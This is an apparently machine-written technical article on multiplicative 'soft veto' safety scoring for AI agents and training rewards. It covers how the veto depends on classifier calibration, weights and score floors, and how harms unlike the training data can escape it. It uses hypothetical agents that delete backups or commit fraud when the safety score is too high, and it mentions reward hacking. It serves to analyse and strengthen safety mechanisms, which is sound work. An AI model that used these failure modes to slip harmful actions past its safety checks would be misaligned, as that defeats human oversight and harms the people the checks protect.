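# Soft vetoes and the calibration of safety classifiers at extreme probabilities

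## How multiplying scores gives one component a veto

A soft veto is a way of steering an automated decision-maker away from harmful actions. The system gives each candidate action several scores, multiplies them and takes the action with the largest product. One score comes from a safety component, usually a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes). When the safety score is close to zero, so is the product, and the system picks another action even though no rule forbids this one. Researchers have used versions of this scheme in planners for self-driving cars, in reinforcement learning and in training chatbots. The formula is older than these uses. Statisticians multiply probabilities to combine experts' opinions, and economists multiply gains to settle a bargain.

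Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's server and finds the disk full. It can compress old log files, ask the administrator and wait, or delete the backups. Each action has a usefulness score *u* and an acceptability score *s*. The acceptability score is the safety component's output, a number between 0 and 1 that equals one minus the estimated probability of harm. With some made-up numbers:

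| Action | *u* | *s* | Product *u* × *s* | Average 0.75*u* + 0.25*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old log files | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 | 0.698 |
| Ask the administrator and wait | 0.20 | 0.999 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Delete the backups | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.713 |

Deleting the backups scores highest under the weighted average, which counts usefulness three times as heavily as acceptability. Under the product, compressing the logs scores highest and deleting the backups scores lowest, more than 200 times lower than asking. An action's veto strength is 1/*s*, the factor by which the safety component lowers its overall score. It is 1,000 for deleting the backups and barely above 1 for compressing the logs.

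An average with equal weights would have got this case right (0.795 for the logs against 0.476 for the backups), but the protection an average gives depends on its weights. To guarantee that protection, a designer has to make the safety weight larger than the most the other terms can add up to. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) takes this approach in a training reward for models that handle both images and text, using a weighted sum in which the safety term dominates. An average also barely changes when a score already near zero falls further. Cutting *s* from 0.01 to 0.00001 lowers the average in the table by less than 0.003 but divides the product by a thousand.

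A hard veto uses a rule or threshold to remove an option, whatever its other scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, used one in a controller for simulated insulin dosing and robot navigation. The controller discards every action whose predicted risk exceeds a set limit and picks the best of the rest, or the least risky action if none remain. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied a filter that removed every candidate movement with a predicted violation. The filter removed all the candidates at 268 decisions when there were five per decision, at 3 decisions when there were thirty, and at none when there were fifty or more. A soft veto avoids this problem because it still ranks the options when they all look bad.

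### The product of experts

Machine learning has a name for the multiplying rule. Hinton, in *Products of Experts*, proposed it for modelling complicated data such as images of handwritten digits. An "expert" here is a model that assigns a probability to every possible data point, and each expert can specialise in one constraint: for sentences, one might cover the agreement of tenses and another the agreement of subject and verb. The product of experts multiplies their probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one:

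p(x) = p₁(x) · p₂(x) · … · pₙ(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over all possible x. For an agent that ranks actions, the rescaling divides every action's score by the same Z and leaves the order alone, so ranking by *u* × *s* is ranking by a product of two experts.

Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In the server example, compressing the logs has a log score of −0.51 − 0.01 = −0.52, and deleting the backups has a log score of −0.05 − 6.91 = −6.96. As *s* approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no finite usefulness can outweigh a true zero. Hinton (2000), in *Modelling High-Dimensional Data by Combining Simple Experts*, shows that for yes-or-no variables, multiplying the experts' distributions means adding their log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at an even chance, 2.2 at 90%, 6.9 at 99.9%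 and −6.9 at 0.1%, with no upper or lower bound. Neural classifiers compute the log-odds first and then convert it to a probability. When *s* is near zero, its log-odds and its logarithm are almost equal (−6.907 and −6.908 at 0.001), so the log-odds a safety classifier computes is approximately what the veto adds to an action's log score.

The alternative to a product is a mixture, which is a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' distributions. A mixture behaves as though someone picked one expert at random to generate the data. If one expert gives a point zero probability, the point can still get probability from the others. In a product, as Hinton observes, a low probability from one expert rules out a point that has high probability under all the others, and if that probability is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the other experts assign.

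This makes overconfident experts dangerous in a product. If one expert wrongly assigns zero probability to a good data point, the product is zero whatever the other experts assign. A vague expert, which spreads its probability almost evenly, does almost no damage. In Hinton's first demonstration, which used 15 experts, the five unneeded experts stayed vague. Wrongful vetoes make a safety system somewhat less useful, but failing to give a harmful action a low score is the more serious safety concern.

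The same demonstration also shows that second failure on a small scale. The data were tight clusters of points on a grid, with one grid position empty. The fitted model represented each cluster as the intersection of two elongated bands, with one expert per band. When Hinton drew new points from the model, some landed on the empty position. That is a reasonable guess for a model of data, but a safety mechanism that worked this way would let through something absent from the training data because no expert had learned to rate it low. Hinton conceded that a product may accidentally give high probability to distant regions that training never visited, although he thought this unlikely where the log-probability surface is smooth.

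### Opinion pools and bargains

Statisticians reached the same formula while studying how to combine several experts' probabilities into one. A linear pool averages the probabilities. A logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric mean and rescales it, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to averaging the log-odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with one forecaster at 0.001 and another at 0.5, for which the logarithmic pool with equal weights is about 0.03. The linear pool is 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities without weights and then rescaling gives 0.001, because the forecaster at 0.5 has log-odds of zero and adds nothing to the sum.

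*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) treats the geometric pool and full multiplication as weighted sums of log-odds. The geometric pool gives each report a weight of one half, and full multiplication gives each a weight of one. Both formulas become 0/0 if one report is exactly 0 and the other exactly 1. The choice between them matters a good deal to someone who needs a probability, but not to an agent that only needs the top option, because taking the square root of every product leaves their order unchanged. Unequal weights do change the order.

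*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a practical reason to prefer the logarithmic pool, which is that an expert's low probabilities affect it more than they affect the linear pool. The logarithmic pool also has two consistency properties, which *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains. If the weights sum to one, a group gets the same answer whether it pools its opinions before or after updating them on new evidence, and removing some hypotheses leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged. The linear pool has a different consistency property, described in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013). It gives an event the same probability whether the group pools over detailed outcomes and adds them up or pools over the event directly. Since each pool is consistent in a different way, these properties do not settle which one to use.

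In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) treat an AI system as a committee of sub-agents and use the term "veto effect" for what happens when one member of a logarithmic pool assigns an outcome zero probability. They derive the logarithmic pool as the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) from the pool to each member. That divergence is infinite if the pool gives any probability to an outcome that a member rates at zero, so the pool must rate it at zero too. The linear pool minimises the divergence in the reverse direction, which a member's zero does not make infinite, so the outcome can keep a positive probability. Lee and colleagues assume for their results that every distribution is strictly positive, which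 rules out absolute vetoes and leaves members with only soft ones.

In bargaining theory, John Nash's solution picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal, so an agreement that leaves one party with no gain scores zero however well the others do. Rescaling one party's utility multiplies every agreement's product by the same constant, which doesn't change which agreement is chosen, so the method doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash bargaining with Kelly betting (sizing bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth) and several other methods that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently an expected logarithm.

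Multiplying scores appeals to designers of cautious agents because they need not set an exchange rate between usefulness and safety, a doubtful action is discounted where a threshold would reject it, and no benefit, however large, can offset a safety score of zero. The product can also be read as a probability. If *u* is the chance that an action achieves its purpose, *s* the chance that it does no harm, and the two are independent, then *u* × *s* is the chance of both. But this reading counts a harmful outcome as worth nothing, the same as a failed attempt, when most harms are much worse than that. A safety component also has to estimate its factor, which bargaining theory takes as known.

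### From exact zeros to learned scores

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, both scored between 0 and 1. An answer that severely violates the content policy has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Borderline answers fall in between. The safety score measures the degree of compliance with a policy, so it is similar to the acceptability score but not quite a probability. In controlled experiments, the new training improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and kept it about the same on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones. The experiments replaced the entire safety-training procedure, so they can't isolate the effect of the multiplication. *SCPO* (2023), a reinforcement-learning method, also multiplies an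 action's reward by a learned safety value, so an action certain to break the constraint gets a reward of 0.

Self-driving research shows most clearly what changes when a learned score replaces a true one. NAVSIM is a benchmark that grades the path a planner proposes for the car. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives its formula:

score = no at-fault collision × stays in drivable area × (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

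The first two terms are gates. A violation sets the term to zero, which makes the whole score zero. The qualities in the bracket are only averaged. The benchmark can give exact zeros because it checks the path against recorded facts about the scene.

A car on the road has no such record, so planners learn to predict the benchmark's scores. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network for each of six sub-scores, combines the outputs, and selects the path with the highest total. When trained on the standard data, its planner averages 98.9 out of 100 on the benchmark's collision term. The selected path therefore still failed the check in some scenes, either because the learned score missed the collision or because no better candidate was available. *SWIFT* (2026) also applies the NAVSIM formula to learned sub-scores, which lie strictly between 0 and 1, so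 the gate can be small but never zero.

Weights can weaken the veto further. *Hydra-MDP* (2024), an earlier planner, adds up weighted logarithms of its learned sub-scores, which is equivalent to a product with each factor raised to the power of its weight. It sets the weights by grid search, partly to compensate for imperfectly learned scores, and the weights on the collision and drivable-area terms were typically between 0.1 and 1. At a weight of 0.1, a score of 0.001 becomes a factor of about 0.5, so it roughly halves the product instead of dividing it by 1,000.

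A score of exactly zero blocks an action whatever the other scores are, but a learned classifier's lowest scores are small but not zero, and a large enough advantage in the other scores can outweigh them. The protection therefore depends entirely on how small the classifier's scores are for harmful actions. If the server agent's classifier had scored the deletion of the backups at 0.7, the product would have been 0.665, and the agent would have deleted them.

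Two properties of a classifier affect whether such numbers can be trusted. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The second is how the classifier behaves on out-of-distribution inputs, which are kinds of input that were rare or absent in its training data. A classifier normally returns a score for these too. Suppose the server agent's classifier was trained on examples of deleted files and leaked passwords, and the agent considers revoking the encryption key that the backups depend on. The classifier will still return an acceptability score, which will be multiplied with the others as usual.

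## How close to zero the score must be

In the server example, the agent deletes the backups if the classifier gives that action an acceptability score of 0.7 and compresses the logs if the score is 0.6. The choice changes at 0.625, which is not a demanding standard, but with other numbers the same calculation gives limits of one in a thousand or one in a million.

### When the agent takes the largest product

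Take a harmful option h and a safe option b, and suppose the designer raises the acceptability score to a power w to make the safety component count for more or less. Option h loses when

u(h) · s(h)^w < u(b) · s(b)^w

Solving for the harmful option's score gives the condition for the veto to hold:

s(h) < s(b) · (u(b) / u(h))^(1/w)

For the server agent, w is 1 and the limit is 0.99 × 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.625. The limit is this high because the two actions are about equally useful. It would be 0.21 if asking the administrator were the only alternative.

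A trading agent might be able to earn 1,000 times as much from fraud as from its best honest trade. If the honest trade has an acceptability score of 0.99, the fraud's score must be below 0.00099 (a log-odds of about −6.9) when w is 1, or below about 0.031 when w is 2. The table gives the limit for other cases, again with s(b) at 0.99.

| Weight w | Harmful option 10 times as useful | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
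|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.00000099 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.00099 | 0.00000099 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.00099 |

Only the ratio of the two acceptability scores matters. A classifier that lowered every score tenfold would look more cautious but wouldn't change the agent's choices. The limit also depends on the agent's other options, whereas a classifier normally scores each option on its own. So no single score is low enough in every case, and the agent is hardest to protect when its safe options are nearly useless.

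Raising w strengthens the veto, but it also magnifies small differences between harmless options. At w = 1, a harmless action that scores 0.90 is at a disadvantage of 1.1 to 1 against one that scores 0.99. At w = 10 the disadvantage is 2.6 to 1, and the agent starts to pass over useful actions because their scores are slightly lower.

A minimum score also limits the veto. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for training recommender systems, combines several rewards in a weighted geometric mean and raises any normalised reward below 0.0001 to that value, so that one low score cannot reduce the total to zero. None of those rewards concerns safety. But if an acceptability score had the same minimum and w were 1, a harmful option would win whenever it was more than 9,900 times as useful as the safe one.

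### When the agent samples

Agents built on language models often choose their actions at random, with some more likely than others. A soft veto can also work for these agents if the probability of choosing each action is proportional to its base probability times its acceptability score. The base probability is the model's probability of choosing the action before the safety component is applied. The odds of a harmful choice are then the base odds multiplied by s(h)/s(b).

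Suppose 10% of the base probability is on harmful actions, and the classifier scores these at 0.01 and safe actions at 0.99. The harmful share of choices is

0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.0011

or about 0.11%. That is a ninety-fold reduction, and for a single choice it may be good enough. Over 1,000 independent choices, though, the chance of at least one harmful one is about two in three. To bring the rate down to one harmful choice in a million, the score on harmful actions has to be near 0.000009, a log-odds of −11.6. Even then, an agent that made a million choices would have a 63% chance of at least one harmful one.

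The example gives every harmful action the same score, which no real classifier does. The harmful share of choices depends on the average score of the harmful actions, weighted by base probability, and a few high scores dominate that average. Suppose the classifier gives a score of zero to actions that make up 99% of the harmful probability and 0.9 to the rest, perhaps because the rest are unlike anything in its training data. The harmful share is then 0.10%, almost the same as when every harmful action scored 0.01. Improving the classifier on the 99% would not help, because those scores are already zero. To bring the harmful share down to one in a million, the actions scored 0.9 could make up no more than about one part in 100,000 of the harmful probability.

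This sampling rule is also the theoretical target of a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the base model. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model, and β sets its strength. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The best possible trained model gives each output a probability proportional to

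base probability × exp(r / β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence of the trained model from this ideal distribution. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the ideal distribution is the optimum.

If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptability score, exp(r/β) is s^(1/β). This matches the sampling rule above when β is 1, and 1/β has the same role as the weight w. In the example, halving β to 0.5 lowers the harmful share from 0.11% to 0.001%, and doubling it to 2 raises the share to 1.1%. A designer who adjusts β to keep the model's language fluent therefore also changes how strong the veto is.

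Using s itself as the reward, instead of its logarithm, gives a much weaker veto. Rewards then run from 0 to 1, so training can raise the probability of the best output relative to the worst by a factor of at most exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1. At that β, harmful outputs with a base probability of 10% and a reward of exactly zero would still make up 3.9% of the ideal model's outputs, whereas multiplying their probability by zero would eliminate them.

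*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward that subtracts a constant C for every response labelled unsafe, which also multiplies the response's probability by a small number, exp(−C/β). Reducing the example's 10% to one in a million requires a C of about 11.6β if the safe and unsafe responses are equally helpful. If the unsafe responses earn a higher helpfulness reward, C must increase by the full difference. Only an infinite C excludes unsafe responses altogether. Large values made training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues kept C moderate and changed the data. They swapped the two responses in pairs where only the preferred one was unsafe, and dropped pairs where both were unsafe.

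These figures describe an ideal optimum, which actual training may not reach. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), standard reinforcement learning eventually samples low-reward outputs so rarely that it cannot reduce their probability further. If one output in a million is harmful, a training run's 100,000 samples will probably not include a harmful one.

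### Multiplication as a logical AND

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used the product form to make a chatbot both helpful and harmless. They started with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each a network trained on pairs of answers that people had compared. Under the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model), the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a person prefers the first, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another.

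Wang and colleagues supplied the comparison by choosing a reference answer and calling an answer "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. The probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability. They used the logarithm of this probability as the training reward, added up over the two properties:

reward = ln σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + ln σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

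If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and answer, the sum is the log-probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless. With a KL penalty, the ideal trained model then samples each answer in proportion to its base probability times a power of the probability that it is both helpful and harmless. This is the sampling agent again, with one factor for each property.

Their worked example compares an answer that has a 90% chance of being good on each property with an answer at 45% on one and 99% on the other. Adding the raw log-odds gives a tie, but multiplying the probabilities favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The contrast is greater at the extremes. An answer with a 0.1% chance of being harmless and a 99.9% chance of being helpful has log-odds that add up to zero, the same as an answer at 50% on both. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.001 for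 the first and 0.25 for the second.

The transformation also limits how small the harmlessness score has to be, because it converts helpfulness into a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If a safe answer has a 50% chance of being helpful, a harmful answer can be at most twice as useful. If the safe answer's harmlessness score is 0.99, the harmful answer then loses under the veto condition whenever its own harmlessness score is below 0.495. An agent whose usefulness is measured in money has no such ceiling.

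Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models of 220 million parameters each, tiny by present standards. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw rewards, using whichever weight worked best. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model. The method produced more wins than the weighted sums, both after reinforcement learning and when the system drew up to 191 answers and kept the top one. It did better even where the model had moved little from its starting point. Reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward model, has little effect there, so Wang and colleagues attributed the improvement to combining the rewards as a logical AND. But these tests measured whether an answer was more harmless than the starting model's typical answer, not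 its probability of harm.

Later results are mixed. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, applied the log-sigmoid to a single reward while training a small Gemma model. The trained model's answers beat the starting model's 47.6% of the time on a standard benchmark that corrects for length. With the untransformed reward, the win rate was only 0.1%, so the log-sigmoid helped a great deal, but it still left the model slightly worse than before training. The plain sigmoid, without the logarithm, reached 70.8%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded to keep training stable. A log-sigmoid is bounded above but falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, and a strong veto depends on that fall. They used only one reward, so they did not directly test the AND.

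*CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined several reward models using log-sigmoid aggregation, as a baseline for predicting which of two answers people prefer. With three models, this method was right 56.6% of the time on one dataset and 59.5% on another, compared with 56.5% and 58.9% for plain averaging. The best single model beat both combinations. All three models scored overall preference, so there was no separate safety score that could have acted as a veto.

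*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) tests a related but milder method. It doubles harmlessness rewards below zero, takes a logarithm of gains above zero, and adds the result to an unchanged helpfulness reward. Excluding ties, a judge model chose the resulting chatbot over one trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. So a steeper penalty can improve a chatbot without a veto, although a large enough helpfulness reward could still outweigh the penalty.

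### Harm counted as zero

So far the difficulty has been to get a small enough score. But a product can choose badly even when the score is exactly right. If p is the probability of harm, the acceptability score is 1 − p, and the product is

u · (1 − p) = (1 − p) · u + p · 0

This is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, in which harm is worth zero.

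Suppose one option is worth 1,000 if all goes well but has a 99% probability of causing harm, and another is worth 5 and is certain to be safe. The first scores 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and the second scores 5, so the agent takes the option that will almost certainly cause harm, even though the classifier's estimate of 99% is correct. If the harm is counted as a loss of 10,000, the first option's expected value is 10 − 9,900 = −9,890, and the safe option is much better.

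With these stakes, the risky option is worth taking only if its probability of harm is below about 9%, but an agent using the product rule takes it at any probability below 99.5%. Between those thresholds, the agent chooses wrongly even with correct information, so perfect calibration is not enough when causing harm is worse than achieving nothing. The rule also gives doing nothing a score of zero if doing nothing has no usefulness, so any option that is somewhat useful and isn't certain to cause harm scores higher.

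The trouble is in where the usefulness scale has its zero. Adding the loss L to every option's usefulness puts the zero at the harmful outcome, and

(1 − p) · (u + L) = (1 − p) · u − p · L + L

The right-hand side is the true expected value plus a constant, so the product now ranks the options correctly. In the example, the two options become worth 11,000 and 10,005, so the veto holds at any acceptability score below 0.91, instead of only below 0.005. A very small score therefore partly substitutes for a missing estimate of how bad the harm is. The correction works only if every harm is equally bad. It also requires someone to supply L, the exchange rate that multiplication was supposed to make unnecessary.

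Several current training rewards give harm a score of zero. OpenAI's reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a severe violation gets the same reward as a perfectly safe but useless answer. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.3 gets more than a compliant one with a helpfulness score of 0.25. *MOCC-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write counsellors' replies, multiplies a weighted sum of its other rewards by a safety gate, so an unsafe reply to someone at risk of suicide gets zero. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a safety score by a format score of 0 or 1, so a correct refusal in a broken format also gets zero. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) deducts 0.4 for each faulty attempt to look up a safety rule, but for an unsafe answer it only withholds the safety reward of up to 1.5.

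A score of zero is less lenient in training than in a single decision, because training favours answers that score higher than the alternatives, so forgoing 1.5 points is a disadvantage. OpenAI's design also ensures that a better alternative exists. Yuan and colleagues count "indirect helpfulness", such as a well-explained refusal or a safer suggestion, so a model that cannot safely answer a question can still score well. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated moderately or highly harmful, against 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled comparison, on a broader set of prompts, also showed less severe failures.

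## What calibration guarantees and what a veto needs

A soft veto depends on how often harmful options get acceptability scores near zero, and calibration does not guarantee that this happens often. In a calibrated classifier, the share of acceptable options at each score matches the score. For example, 90% of the options scored at 0.9 are acceptable, and the other 10% are harmful despite their high score.

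### From one conditional probability to the other

Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(score s | harmful) = P(harmful | score s) × P(score s) / P(harmful)

Calibration sets the first factor on the right to 1 − s. The denominator is the base rate, the share of all options that are harmful. The remaining term, P(score s), is how often the classifier gives that score, and calibration hardly restricts it. A calibrated classifier may never give a score near zero, in which case it vetoes nothing.

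Meteorologists have long treated these as separate qualities of a forecast. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, factored the joint distribution of forecasts and observations in two ways. The distribution of observations given each forecast shows calibration, and the distribution of forecasts given each observation shows discrimination, which is how well the forecasts separate the occasions when the event happens from those when it doesn't.

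One set of forecasts can be better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown (2002) gives figures for two experienced forecasters who estimated the probability of in-flight icing near large American cities. For periods 12 to 18 hours ahead, their average probability was 0.52, and icing occurred 52% of the time, but their average was only slightly higher when icing occurred (0.59) than when it did not (0.45). For periods 1 to 8 hours ahead, they overestimated the risk (0.46 on average, against a frequency of 0.35) but separated the two cases much better, with averages of 0.66 and 0.37. Agreement between the averages is only the weakest form of calibration, but the stronger forms don't guarantee discrimination either.

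In the extreme case, a classifier can give every option the same score and still be perfectly calibrated. If one option in a thousand is harmful, a constant 0.999 probability of being safe achieves this. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this kind of constant predictor to show how little plain calibration requires, since building one takes only an estimate of one average. Such a classifier is useless as a veto because it lowers every option's product by the same 0.1%.

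### A calibrated classifier that misses a tenth of the harm

A more realistic classifier can look very good and still fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 options are harmful and the classifier assigns only two scores.

| Score | Options | Harmful | Share acceptable | Share of all harmful options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.001 | 901 | 900 | 0.1% | 90% |
| about 0.9999 | 999,099 | 100 | 99.99% | 10% |

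The share of acceptable options matches the score in both rows, so the classifier is calibrated. It also has a veto strength of about 900 on most of the harmful options. The classifier does not veto the other 100, because they have the same score as almost every safe option, so the most useful option in that row will win.

If an agent samples its actions and would be equally likely to pick any of the million options without the veto, the veto lowers the harmful share of its choices from 0.1% to about 0.01%. Nearly all of the remaining harmful choices come from the 100 misses.

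Errors near 0 have different effects from errors near 1. Near 0, a score that is too low blocks a safe option, and a score that is too high (0.01 where 0.0001 would be right) weakens a veto the agent should respect. Near 1, an error lets harm through. Suppose the classifier also gave the low score to 450 safe options. A third of the options in that row would then be acceptable instead of 0.1%, so the classifier would be very badly calibrated there. The agent would lose 450 options it could have used, but no additional harm would get through.

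Suppose instead that 450 of the harmful options moved from the low score to the high one. The share of harm among the high-scoring options would rise from 0.01% to 0.055%. That is a calibration error of less than 0.05 percentage points, but 55% of the harmful options would escape the veto.

Correcting the high score from 0.9999 to 0.99945 would restore calibration but would not block any option, because every product in the row would fall by the same 0.045%. Any method that only converts old scores into new ones has this limitation, since options with the same old score get the same new score.

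Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found a similar pattern in language models used as content moderators. Each model judged the same set of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error (0.127, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy) but missed 54% of the harmful content, more than any other. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest calibration error, 0.368, and missed only 8%, but it also flagged 85% of the harmless content. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which rescales each model's log-odds by a single fitted number. This cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. These are small open models and none is close to perfectly calibrated, so the result shows only that ranking moderators by calibration error can put the worst one for a veto first.

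Calibration is still useful. In *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015) prove that if a medical model's estimated risks match the observed rates at every level of risk, treating everyone above some risk threshold does at least as well, on average, as treating all patients or none. They measure this by net benefit, which is the number of treated patients who needed treatment minus the number who didn't, with the second number weighted by the harm that the threshold implies.

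The same analysis applies to blocking an option as to treating a patient. If a harm is 1,000 times as bad as losing a safe option, blocking the 901 low-scoring options has a net benefit of about 900 harms avoided, compared with 1 for blocking everything. If a harm is 100,000 times as bad, blocking everything is better, with a net benefit of 990 compared with 900. A designer can work this out from the calibrated score of 0.9999, which means that one in ten thousand of the options with that score is harmful. But the guarantee applies to decisions made with a threshold set according to the stakes. The product rule has no such threshold, and it treats 0.9999 as practically the same as 1.

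### Harms that an average hides

Suppose the 100 missed harms all come from one new kind of action, such as revoking an encryption key that the backups depend on. There are 200 options of this kind, each with an even chance of being harmful, so their correct score is 0.5, but the classifier gives them 0.9999. The other 998,899 options with that score are all safe, so the average is still correct. For the new kind of action, though, the classifier underestimates the probability of harm by a factor of 5,000.

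The statistical name for this problem is grouping loss, a term that *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) credits to Kull and Flach. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a cancer-risk model. Of the people to whom the model assigns a risk of 60%, exactly 60% have cancer, but they could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. A forecast's expected error splits into three parts:

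expected error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss is the gap between each score and the observed average for that score. The irreducible loss comes from randomness that no forecaster could predict. The grouping loss is the variation in true probability among cases with the same score, which is the variance if the error is a squared difference. For the high-scoring options in the example, that variance is only about 0.00005, even though those options include every missed harm. The grouping loss reflects the problem, but because it is averaged over all options, it can be tiny even when the problem is serious.

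Grouping loss is also hard to measure, because nobody observes the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take cases with similar scores, use a decision tree to divide them into regions, and compare the observed rates between regions. This method misses differences within a region, so it gives only a lower bound. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that an upper bound is hard to obtain. For example, if a predictor puts the chance of heads at 50%, the coin may be fair, or the predictor may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. A test may therefore find no grouping loss because it divided the cases in the wrong way.

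Perez-Lebel and colleagues' results are worrying for a veto on novel harms. They tested 15 image classifiers and detected little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. On paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. They also tested a language model trained to recognise five topics, and found no evidence of grouping loss on those topics but did find it on five others the model had not been trained on. Recalibration did not remove grouping loss. After recalibration, one image classifier's confidence matched its average accuracy at each confidence level, but the classifier was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others.

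Standard recalibration can even slightly increase grouping loss. In one example in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), it raised a language model's estimated grouping loss from 0.95 to 1.14. A method that also corrected for subgroups reduced the estimate to zero.

### Calibration within subgroups

The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration separately in many overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a protection against discrimination. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan and be perfectly calibrated, but the members who are good risks would lose out. Under multicalibration, the lender's predictions must be calibrated for every group that a specified class of simple computations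 can pick out, such as "applicants with these four attributes". The algorithm in the paper finds a group in which the predictions are off, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more. Given labelled examples of key revocations and a way to pick them out, the algorithm could lower their score from 0.9999 towards 0.5.

Such guarantees cover only groups above a minimum share of the population, γ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound in which the sufficient number of examples grows as 1/γ^1.5. The key revocations make up 0.02% of the options, so by this formula they need about 11,000 times as many examples as a group that makes up 10%. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. At an error of 0.001, ignoring constants and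 logarithmic factors, that is a billion examples instead of a million. The paper's definition also weights a group's error by the group's size. An error of 0.5 on 0.02% of the options counts as 0.0001, so a classifier could pass at a tolerance of 0.001 while being completely wrong about the new kind of harm.

Multicalibration works at scale where data are plentiful. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. It finds the groups automatically by fitting decision trees to the remaining errors. On more than 120 models, it reduced calibration error in 86% of cases.

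Tax and colleagues also had to keep trees from wrongly predicting a probability of zero. A tree can split off a small set of cases that happens to contain only negative examples, and the fit then improves if the predicted probability for that set drops to zero, even if positives do sometimes occur there. If a positive is a harm, this means scoring a group as perfectly safe because no harm has turned up in it yet. To prevent this, they require a minimum total of p(1 − p) in each set, where p is the predicted probability. Four cases at p = 0.5 add up to 1, whereas at p = 0.0001 it takes about 10,000. This sensibly guards against false certainty, but the 200 key revocations add up to only 0.02, so the same rule could prevent the trees from separating them from the safe options.

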